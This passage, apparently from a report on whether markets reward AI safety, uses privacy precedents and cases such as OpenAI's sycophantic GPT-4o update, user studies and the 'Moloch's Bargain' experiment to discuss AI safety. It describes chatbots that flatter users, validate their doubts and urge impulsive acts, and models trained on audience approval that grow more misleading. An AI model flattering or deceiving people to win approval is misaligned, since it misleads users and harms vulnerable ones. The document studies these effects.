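But those buyers mainly check whether a model could cause them losses, and their auditors can't see what the same model does for other customers. The auditors also can't test a model that the developer keeps for its own staff.

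## What privacy marketing shows about buyers who say they care

Privacy is the closest precedent for selling a kind of safety that buyers can't inspect. Most people say they care about it, but they can't see what an app does with their data and seldom find out afterwards. Companies have still advertised it for years, and researchers have measured what customers do when they have to give something up for privacy and when they don't.

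### What iPhone owners chose when refusing was free

Apple has sold the iPhone on privacy since at least 2019, when it put up a billboard in Las Vegas reading "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." It earns most of its money from devices, so it needs user data less than Google or Meta, which depend on advertising.

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different companies' apps. Before April 2021, apps could read it unless the owner had found the setting that blocked them. Apple then introduced App Tracking Transparency, which reversed the default. An app must now use a standard window to ask permission before tracking the user across other companies' apps and websites, and Apple withholds the identifier unless the user agrees.

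*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the effect using data on billions of ads in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more to reach a user they could track. If an ad shown to an untrackable user sells for $1, the average price drops from about $1.37 to $1.09, or about 20%. That is close to the paper's own estimate that publishers lost 21% of their advertising revenue from Apple users. Koschella runs an advertising-technology company, so the research group is not entirely neutral.

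Some of the 82% of users who couldn't be tracked never saw a request, because they were children, had blocked all such requests in their settings, or used apps that didn't ask. Adjust, a company that measures app advertising, counts only people who saw the window. Of these, 16% agreed in May 2021 and 25% in early 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust (2026) reported that the figure had reached 38% by early 2026. Another measurement company, AppsFlyer, put it at 50% in April 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025). Most people refused at first, but refusal has become less common since.

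The refusals hurt companies that relied on tracking. *Decision 25-D-02* (2025), a ruling by France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, collects their accounts. Criteo, which places targeted ads, handled 61% fewer ads in iPhone apps in August 2021 than in February, but 5% more on Android phones. Adikteev, which helps apps win back former users, lost 67% of its iPhone sales while its Android sales grew by 47%. Meta's finance chief told investors to expect a loss of about $10 billion in 2022. All of these companies had reason to stress the damage, but a weak advertising market would not easily explain why business fell on iPhones while it grew on Android.

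Apple's privacy change might have left iPhone users with fewer or worse apps. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, checked for this by comparing similar apps in Apple's App Store and on Google Play over 18 months. Their estimates imply that the change reduced the number of new apps entering the App Store by about 16% and increased the number leaving by about 7%. The drop in new apps was larger than they treat as trivial, but most of it came right after the change, and entry recovered within weeks.

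Existing apps received slightly fewer new ratings, which Cheyre and colleagues use as a rough measure of downloads. Apps launched after the change did slightly better in their first month than earlier ones had. Average scores hardly changed. Users didn't rush to download the App Store's apps once they were more private, and the apps didn't become noticeably worse. The researchers couldn't see developers' profits, so some developers may have lost money without users being affected.

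The prompt shows that many people will choose privacy when they don't have to pay more, give up a feature or buy a different phone to get it. None of these studies measured whether the prompt increased iPhone sales, which a rival phone maker would want to know before copying it.

### Labels that developers wrote themselves

Apple's other measure required more effort from users and less from developers. In December 2020 the company began showing a privacy label on each app's App Store page, listing the kinds of data the app collects. Developers fill in the labels themselves.

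Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post checked about two dozen app privacy labels in January 2021 and found more than a dozen that were misleading or false. One was for a game whose developer said it collected no data, but the game sent Facebook and Google information that could identify Fowler's phone.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues studied 1,759 British apps in 2022 and found the same problem on a larger scale. About four in five of the apps whose developers claimed to collect no data contained tracking software, and about two thirds contacted a known tracking company as soon as a user first opened them.

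The tracking prompt did better in the same study. Kraft and colleagues report that the share of apps that could read the advertising identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%. But many apps could still collect details about the phone, which can be enough to recognise it again. Apple forbids this practice, called fingerprinting, but an iPhone owner has no easy way to tell whether an app does it.

The identifier was easier to protect because Apple's software stops an app from reading it without permission, whatever the app's developer has promised. The labels depended on developers' honesty, and a developer could get a more attractive label by lying. Outsiders could expose false labels, but only by recording what each app sent over the internet, which few shoppers would do. AI developers' system cards resemble the labels more than the identifier.

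### A protection that also served its seller

Apple also sells advertising. It targets these ads using data from its own services, so it doesn't need the identifier and doesn't show the tracking prompt for them. Competition authorities in several European countries have asked whether Apple was protecting its users, its advertising business or both.

The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It objected that users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice, not that Apple protected privacy beyond what the law requires. Apple's window left no room for the information that privacy law requires, so publishers had to show their own window too. The authority found that this harmed small publishers most, because they have little data of their own. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 over the same double consent, according to JURIST's *Italy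 fines Apple $116 million for breach of competition law* (2025). Apple said it would appeal.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that Apple's prompt for other companies steered users towards refusing, while the prompt for Apple's own ads steered them towards agreeing, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Other companies had to ask about "tracking", under a picture of a warning hand, while Apple asked about "personalised advertising". The writer Nick Heer, whom Michael Tsai quotes in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), noticed that the option to refuse was at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of the one for Apple's ads.

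The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's view but agreed to remove the hand and the word "tracking", make the two prompts more alike, and let publishers explain themselves in up to 4,000 characters instead of a sentence or two. Publishers will also be able to combine the two requests for consent. Apple has four months to make the changes, so the new prompt should appear in Germany around the middle of December.

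The dispute isn't over. Lawyers acting for app developers sued Apple in London for £2 billion in September 2026, according to Michael Tsai's *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (2026). Apple replied that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers."

Some privacy advocates think the authorities made things worse. *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that European privacy law, not Apple, created the second window. That is true, but the French privacy regulator told the competition authority that small changes to Apple's prompt would have made one window enough without weakening the protection.

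The criticism is stronger against the German settlement. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that the settlement weakens a clear warning to the disadvantage of users, after a case that newspaper publishers helped to bring. In 2020 the French privacy regulator praised Apple for mentioning tracking, which it called "essential information", but the German settlement removes the word "tracking".

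The French ruling also shows how much people's answers depend on who asks and how:

| Request | Share of users who agreed |
|---|---|
| Publishers' own consent windows | 65–83% |
| Cookies on websites | 59% |
| Apple's tracking prompt for other companies' apps (2022) | 35–47% |
| Apple's prompt for its own personalised ads | about 20% |

Apple's own ads had the lowest consent rate, even though the German authority thought Apple's prompt steered people towards agreeing. So the wording can't have given Apple a large advantage. But Apple was slower to ask for consent. Until September 2021, it used people's data for its own App Store ads without asking first, and the French privacy regulator later fined it for this.

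Apple may have had another motive, because it would gain if developers gave up ads and charged users instead. It often takes a commission when an app charges its users but usually gets no share of the app's advertising revenue. Few developers made the change, and Reinhold Kesler's four-year study, which PPC Land summarises, found that the prompt made apps only 0.07 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price.

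Despite the mixed motives, the prompt did protect iPhone owners, since far fewer companies could follow them from app to app. The French authority found that Apple could impose it because it had a monopoly over the distribution of iPhone apps. A single newspaper that asked its readers such a blunt question would have lost advertising revenue to papers that didn't. Apple put the question in every other company's app at once, so the prompt worked like a common rule. Competition among app developers had not produced anything like it, though competition among phone makers may have given Apple a reason to impose it.

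### What shoppers paid and students gave away

Experiments can test whether people will give something up for privacy. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) describes one in which participants used a shopping search engine built for the study. They bought real products with their own credit cards and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some saw a simple privacy rating beside each online shop, while others saw no rating or one about something irrelevant.

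INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) describes a journal study in which people shopped online for batteries and a sex toy. Those who saw the shops' privacy ratings tended to buy from shops that protected their data better, and some paid a premium of about 60 cents on a purchase of about $15.

A 4% premium is small, but it would matter to an online shop with thin profit margins. However, the ratings summarised what each shop promised in its privacy policy, so a shop could have earned a good rating without keeping those promises.

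Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*. In 2014, a student club offered every MIT undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. These students first said how much they cared about keeping their transactions private from other students, their digital wallet provider, and the government. The researchers then randomly varied three parts of the sign-up process.

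One part concerned other people's privacy. The form asked students for their friends' email addresses, and half of the students later received a second request that offered a pizza to share with the friends they named. Among these students, 5% gave only invalid addresses when there was no reward, and 2.5% did so when offered the pizza. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the pizza much as everyone else did.

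The pizza halved the refusals, but few students refused even without it. The result is also weaker evidence of indifference to privacy than it seems, because anyone could look up the addresses in MIT's public directory. A student revealed only who their friends were, and those friends stood to get some of the pizza. The two requests also differed in more than the pizza, since one asked for five friends' addresses and the other for three.

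Students also had to choose a wallet from a list in random order. The order affected their choices, which often went against the preferences they had just stated, even when the form explained how private each wallet was. Having to look further down the page was apparently enough to change what some of them chose.

Athey and colleagues showed half of the students a paragraph about software for encrypting messages, which had no bearing on the privacy of Bitcoin payments. Students who read it were less likely to protect themselves by disguising their payments, withholding their phone number and home address, or keeping the wallet separate from their bank account, although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. The researchers suggest that the paragraph gave students an illusion of protection. A company's safety marketing could do similar harm if it reassured customers about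 one danger and made them careless about another.

Athey and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between what the students said and did. The students may have cared about privacy but been swayed by small temptations, in which case they need more protection than a choice can give them. Or they may never have cared much, and saying they did in a survey required no sacrifice. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a company that relied on survey answers would overestimate how many customers it could win with privacy.

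The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), a later version of the MIT study, Athey, Catalini and colleagues conclude that more information about privacy doesn't stop people from acting against their stated preferences. But in the shopping experiment, information did change what people bought. One likely reason is that shoppers saw a single score beside each price, with higher always better, while the students had to weigh privacy from three different groups in an unfamiliar technology. Some shoppers were also buying a product they might have been embarrassed for others to know about.

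### The move from WhatsApp to Signal

In January 2021, WhatsApp users had a chance to act on their privacy concerns without paying anything. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta (then called Facebook), told them to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access to the app. The main changes concerned chats with businesses, and personal messages stayed encrypted. But many people thought Facebook would be able to read their messages, and the alarm spread quickly.

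Many turned to Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit that is funded by donations and collects almost no data. According to Sensor Tower, which tracks app downloads, people installed Signal about 7.5 million times between 6 and 10 January, 43 times as often as in the previous week. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and later dropped its threat to limit the accounts of people who hadn't accepted.

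Signal kept growing, but this did WhatsApp little harm. Press estimates put Signal at about 40 million monthly users in early 2021 and 70 million in early 2025. WhatsApp grew from about 2 billion users in 2020 to more than 3 billion by 2025, gaining roughly 30 times as many people as Signal. Nobody has published how many of the people who installed Signal that January were still using it a year later.

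Installing Signal was easy, but leaving WhatsApp was not, because a messaging app is only useful if one's friends are on it. Many people could keep both. The episode forced WhatsApp to delay its policy and explain it, so a threat to leave can influence a company even if few customers leave. But users made the threat after WhatsApp showed everyone a message with a deadline. Without that message, most users would probably never have read the policy.

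### When people act on what they say

People protected their privacy most often when they had to make one clear choice at the moment it mattered, or when the private option was the default. Before 2021, iPhone owners could block advertisers from reading their phone's advertising identifier, but most American traffic remained trackable. Changing the default cut the trackable share by three quarters without having to change anyone's opinion of advertising. Defaults can also work against users, because a customer who accepts an AI product's standard settings gets whatever protection the developer chose.

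It also helped when the seller didn't need the data. Signal has no advertising business, and Apple could block tracking in other companies' apps without losing much revenue. A seller like this gains little by breaking its promise, so a small reputation margin is enough to make it keep its word. Apple was slower to ask permission for its own advertising. Most AI developers are in a weaker position than Apple, because holding back a dangerous model means giving up sales of their own product.

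Privacy promises were worth more when someone could check them. Researchers can test whether an iPhone app reads the phone's advertising identifier, and Apple's software stops most attempts. Nobody routinely checked apps' privacy labels, so developers could claim to collect nothing while sending data to Facebook.

### Whether customers would notice a safety failure sooner

Someone who thinks the market rewards safety can reply that privacy is an unusually hard case. A person whose data an app has sold may never find out, and if a fraudster later uses the data, the victim can't trace the fraud to the app. A company whose AI agent deletes its database finds out the same day and knows whom to blame. People may ignore privacy because they seldom notice losing it, and they might respond much more strongly to a failure they do notice.

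This reply is good for everyday reliability but weaker for rare failures. Most customers never experience those failures and, like car buyers, would have to learn about them from someone else's tests.

The reply fails when the harm falls on strangers, because customers feel that harm even less than a leak of their own data. The MIT experiment comes closest to this situation because it asked students to reveal information about other people, in this case their friends' email addresses. Nearly all of the students cooperated before they were offered pizza.

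## What AI customers have rewarded

Since 2025, AI companies' customers have had several chances to favour a safer product or a more principled company. Their responses have depended on who was buying and whom the safeguard protected. Consumers choose a chatbot for their own use, while businesses choose tools whose mistakes they may be held responsible for, so the two groups may reward different things.

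### The update that test users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began to flatter people. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

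OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt wrong. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

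The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Customers' ratings helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers, and for this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

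Once everyone had the update, the most vocal users complained that the flattery was absurd, and OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw it. This seems to be only a partial case of customers punishing a bad product, because OpenAI went back only to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

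### When OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but OpenAI considered the danger serious enough to change ChatGPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

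Many users were furious because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o at the same time. Some had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Willison (2025), a software blogger, pointed out that OpenAI had given no notice, so part of the anger was about how it made the change. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

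In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to four employees, he said the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One of his goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A goal like this might not protect the most vulnerable people because, by OpenAI's figures, they are a small share of its users. After GPT-5's release, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of them left, OpenAI would lose at most 0.22% of its users, far fewer than a 5% gain would add. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. Even so, lawsuits probably give the company a stronger reason to protect these users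 than the fear of losing them as customers. By November, it faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

Heavy use isn't a reliable sign that customers are benefiting. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappiness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse, but a company that judges satisfaction by daily visits would count these people as satisfied either way.

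OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite another protest. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That share understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for people who paid. Some of its admirers may also have switched to newer models, which let users choose a friendlier style.

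### Do people prefer flattery?

Online opinion about sycophancy is divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found serious concern about it in 9.5% of the discussions and approval in 10%.

Experiments give a better idea of what people choose. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one that did not flatter them. The flattered group ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper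 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the flattered group rated their chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality.

Part of the harm in this experiment falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology and has no say in which chatbot the user picks.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

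*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do. The share rose to 77% when the researchers told it to be more encouraging.

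Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Model quality mattered more. Participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. The ordinary chatbot also improved their accuracy on questions with a right answer, despite its flattery.

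These results are consistent if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary flattery with none, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a larger amount. The subject matters too, since a correction is more useful to someone deciding how to invest than to someone who wants sympathy after a quarrel.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All were sycophantic, but they had not become clearly more so since 2024. Competition may therefore have led companies to settle on a level of flattery that users enjoy, rather than to keep increasing it, though that level is bad for some users.

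### Training a model to win an audience

OpenAI's thumbs-up score made users' approval one part of training. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when an audience's approval is the only aim of training. The researchers used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. In the more successful of two training methods, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

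The instructions told the models to stay truthful. A separate AI model checked the results for false or misleading claims:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
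| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One sales pitch written by the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In the sixth case, Llama's posts became more accurate but encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often (1.4% of posts, up from 1.0%).

The increases are less dramatic than they sound as percentages. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more in every thousand pitches. It is also unclear whether the lies won the contests, because Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often.

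El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). These people never received the product, so they could not find out whether the pitch was true. A real shop might lose customers who discovered that its pitch was false. But in politics and on social media, the misled audience may never find out, and the AI company's paying customer is the candidate or influencer.

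### What users would pay for

Few studies put a price on safety for AI users. The closest measure concerns privacy. Jennifer Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. They chose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled their data, which let Zou estimate what each protection was worth to them:

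| Protection | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

Users valued keeping human readers out at $9.45 for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive. These figures come from answers about hypothetical plans, and people often say they value privacy more than their choices suggest. More than 80% of the users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained on what they wrote. All three protections benefit the subscriber, so the survey doesn't measure what anyone would pay to make a chatbot less useful to fraudsters.

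Trust alone doesn't attract many consumers. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. One reason may be that people come to trust Claude by using it. Of its users, 76% ranked it among the three most trustworthy assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. People who already trusted Anthropic may also have been more likely to try Claude.

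### After the Grok deepfakes

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Platformer had already noted in August 2025 that xAI had made it trivially easy to create fake nude pictures of celebrities. The users who made the deepfakes got what they wanted from the product, and the victims were other people.

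Grok still had many users five months after the scandal. In Zou's survey, 20% of American AI users had used it in the past month, about the same share as Meta's assistant, though only 1.8% used it as their main assistant. A single survey can't show whether Grok had lost users since January, or whether any who left objected to the deepfakes.

SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called, gained ground in Kharazian's payment records in the autumn, nine months after the deepfake scandal. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but businesses were still signing up.

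### After Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was the opposite case, in which a company gave up business to protect people other than its customers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

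Consumers reacted the other way, and within days Claude topped Apple's download chart. The people who installed it gained no extra protection as users, so this is the best sign so far that some consumers will reward a company for protecting other people.

It is weaker evidence of lasting demand, because a download chart shows which apps people install, not which they keep, and installing a free chatbot takes little effort. In June, about 34% of American AI users had used Claude in the past month, but without a matching survey from before the dispute, nobody can tell how many started using it because of the refusal. Some people may have downloaded it to protest against the Trump administration, or because they had just heard of it in the news.

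The timing also suggests that people were not judging Anthropic's safety as a whole. Downloads rose even though, at about the same time, the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. That change was harder to explain in a headline than a refusal to build autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon was also a customer, and a well-informed one that could read the contract terms. It wanted fewer restrictions and took its business to a supplier whose terms it accepted.

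### Why businesses choose Claude

Anthropic's success with business customers is the main evidence for Jack Clark's bet that safer technology makes more money. Anthropic now leads clearly in Menlo Ventures' figures, but OpenAI disputed an earlier Menlo survey that put Anthropic at about a third of the market and OpenAI at 25%. According to Kahn, figures the companies gave investors in 2025 showed a narrower lead, with Anthropic earning $3.1 billion in revenue from business customers and OpenAI $2.9 billion.

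Market share doesn't show why customers bought, but some cared about safety. A manager at Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support that view. Many business customers also believe that Claude is harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech.

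Most of the other customers in Kahn's article gave different reasons:

| Customer | Use of Claude | What made it attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Figma (design software) | Building working apps from written instructions | Consistently good code |
| Microsoft | Spreadsheets and presentations in Office | Better results than OpenAI's models |
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Reports on clinical trials | Cut the work from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes |
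| IBM | Updating old business software | Works well with IBM's own code |

Figma still uses OpenAI's and Google's models for other features, which suggests it didn't choose Claude mainly because the others were unsafe. Although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, it switched to Claude because Claude did the work better. Anthropic also gained customers through Amazon, which has built Claude into the world's largest cloud service.

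Ordinary users show the same pattern. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding tasks, nearly five times its overall share. Trust in Anthropic should help Claude in every kind of task, so its higher share in coding suggests that users choose it for its coding ability.

Anthropic's executives reply that safety and ability can't be separated. Kate Jensen, who runs its American business, told Kahn that customers choose Claude because it rarely makes things up and does what they ask. If safety includes reliability, safety probably explains a good deal of Anthropic's revenue. But a company could make its coding tool reliable for purely commercial reasons, and the reliability would not make the tool less useful to a hacker.

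Independent evidence also suggests that buyers prioritise performance. In Futurum's survey, the leading measures of success were productivity and cost. Mowshowitz's account of complaints about data retention suggests that buyers care about contract terms when those terms affect them. Some customers pressed Anthropic to release Mythos early despite a safeguard meant to protect others.

### The pull of cheaper models

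Price limits how much AI companies can earn from any of this. If Menlo's figures for open-weight models' usage and spending cover the same market, an open model costs less than a fifth as much to use as a closed one. Businesses that choose the open model give up some ability, and perhaps some safety, to save money.

An open-weight model can be safer for the buyer but more dangerous for everyone else. A bank that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send customers' data to an AI developer. But anyone can alter the model, so a criminal can remove its safeguards.

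Many businesses can use more than one model. IBM's coding tool combines Claude with other models, and Rob Thomas, its chief commercial officer, told Kahn that building it on Claude alone would probably have made it too expensive. A buyer can pay for a reliable model where mistakes are costly and use a cheap one for everything else.

### Which safety each market has paid for

Businesses have paid for protection from losses they would bear themselves, especially for models that work reliably and keep information confidential. The evidence is strongest in finance and health care. In other industries, this demand is hard to distinguish from a preference for better software, but it still gives developers who want those sales a reason to make their products more dependable.

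Consumers have been less willing to pay for safety. They objected to flattery when it became ridiculous, but many enjoyed it in a milder form, and some paid to get it back after OpenAI released a safer model. Their support for Anthropic against the Pentagon shows that they can care about strangers when a company takes a simple public stand, though that support required only a free download.

Customers in both markets have yet to show that they will pay more, or wait longer for a better model, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

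## Whether being first paid more than being careful

Buyers can seldom reward a company for holding back a product, because they usually don't know about it. The launches of 2022 and 2023 are an exception. Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, both held them back at least partly for safety, and their reasons later became public. How the three companies have done since then gives some idea of how much a company loses by being cautious.

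### Two chatbots the public could not use

By 2020 Google had a chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA. Two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted the company to release a public demo. Fox Business's *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that executives turned them down several times, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

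The executives were also protecting a business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, while OpenAI had no search business to protect. A chatbot that gave people false information or insulted them could have driven some of Google's users away. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts that a profitable firm with a good name will be cautious, because it has a lot to lose. In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, were still telling staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

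Google's caution first drove away staff. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose chatbots play famous or invented people. Google later paid a large sum to bring Shazeer back.

Character released its software in 2022. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. This penalty for releasing a chatbot came long after the penalty for holding one back.

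Something similar happened at Anthropic, though the evidence is mostly the company's own account. In the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude. Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him he suspected the decision was right, but "it's not totally clear-cut."

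The story suits a company that markets itself as careful, and a firm of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway. If the story is accurate, one developer's restraint delayed the race by about three months.

### ChatGPT and the alarm at Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kevin Roose of the New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had ordered the launch in mid-November, partly because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot before their next big model, GPT-4, was ready. Staff updated an older model and released it 13 days after the order. The launch then alarmed OpenAI's rivals.

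ChatGPT made things up, but OpenAI faced few consequences for that at first. The first serious penalty came four months after the launch, when Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block Italian users for about four weeks. The authority objected mainly to how the company handled personal data. By then ChatGPT had perhaps 100 million users.

ChatGPT was not the first chatbot of its kind to reach the public. Meta had released one called BlenderBot in August 2022, to little interest. In mid-November Meta put up a demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took it down after about three days because scientists had shown that it produced confident nonsense. Being early helped neither product. In a remark preserved in the AI Incident Database, the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that ChatGPT's real achievement was making safety work well enough to avoid such scandals.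 If he was right, ChatGPT succeeded partly because OpenAI had been more careful than Meta, at least about what users could see.

A panel of senior Google executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Pichai declared a "code red", and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin returned to help. The New York Times saw a slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products. Accuracy and safety were priorities for the search chatbot, but other products had "a lower bar", and Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it. The company also set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

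Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) suggests how far Google's standards moved. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and in December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her group that some compromises might be necessary. A product would still need to score 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, it might not have to reach 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

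This is some of the most direct evidence that rivalry lowers a company's safety standards. Google had refused for two years to release this kind of technology, then changed its rules within weeks of a competitor's launch. The old rules may have been too strict, and Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot, saw some good in the change. But Google relaxed the rules because of the competitor's launch, not because it had learned that chatbots were safer than it thought.

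### One wrong answer and several threats

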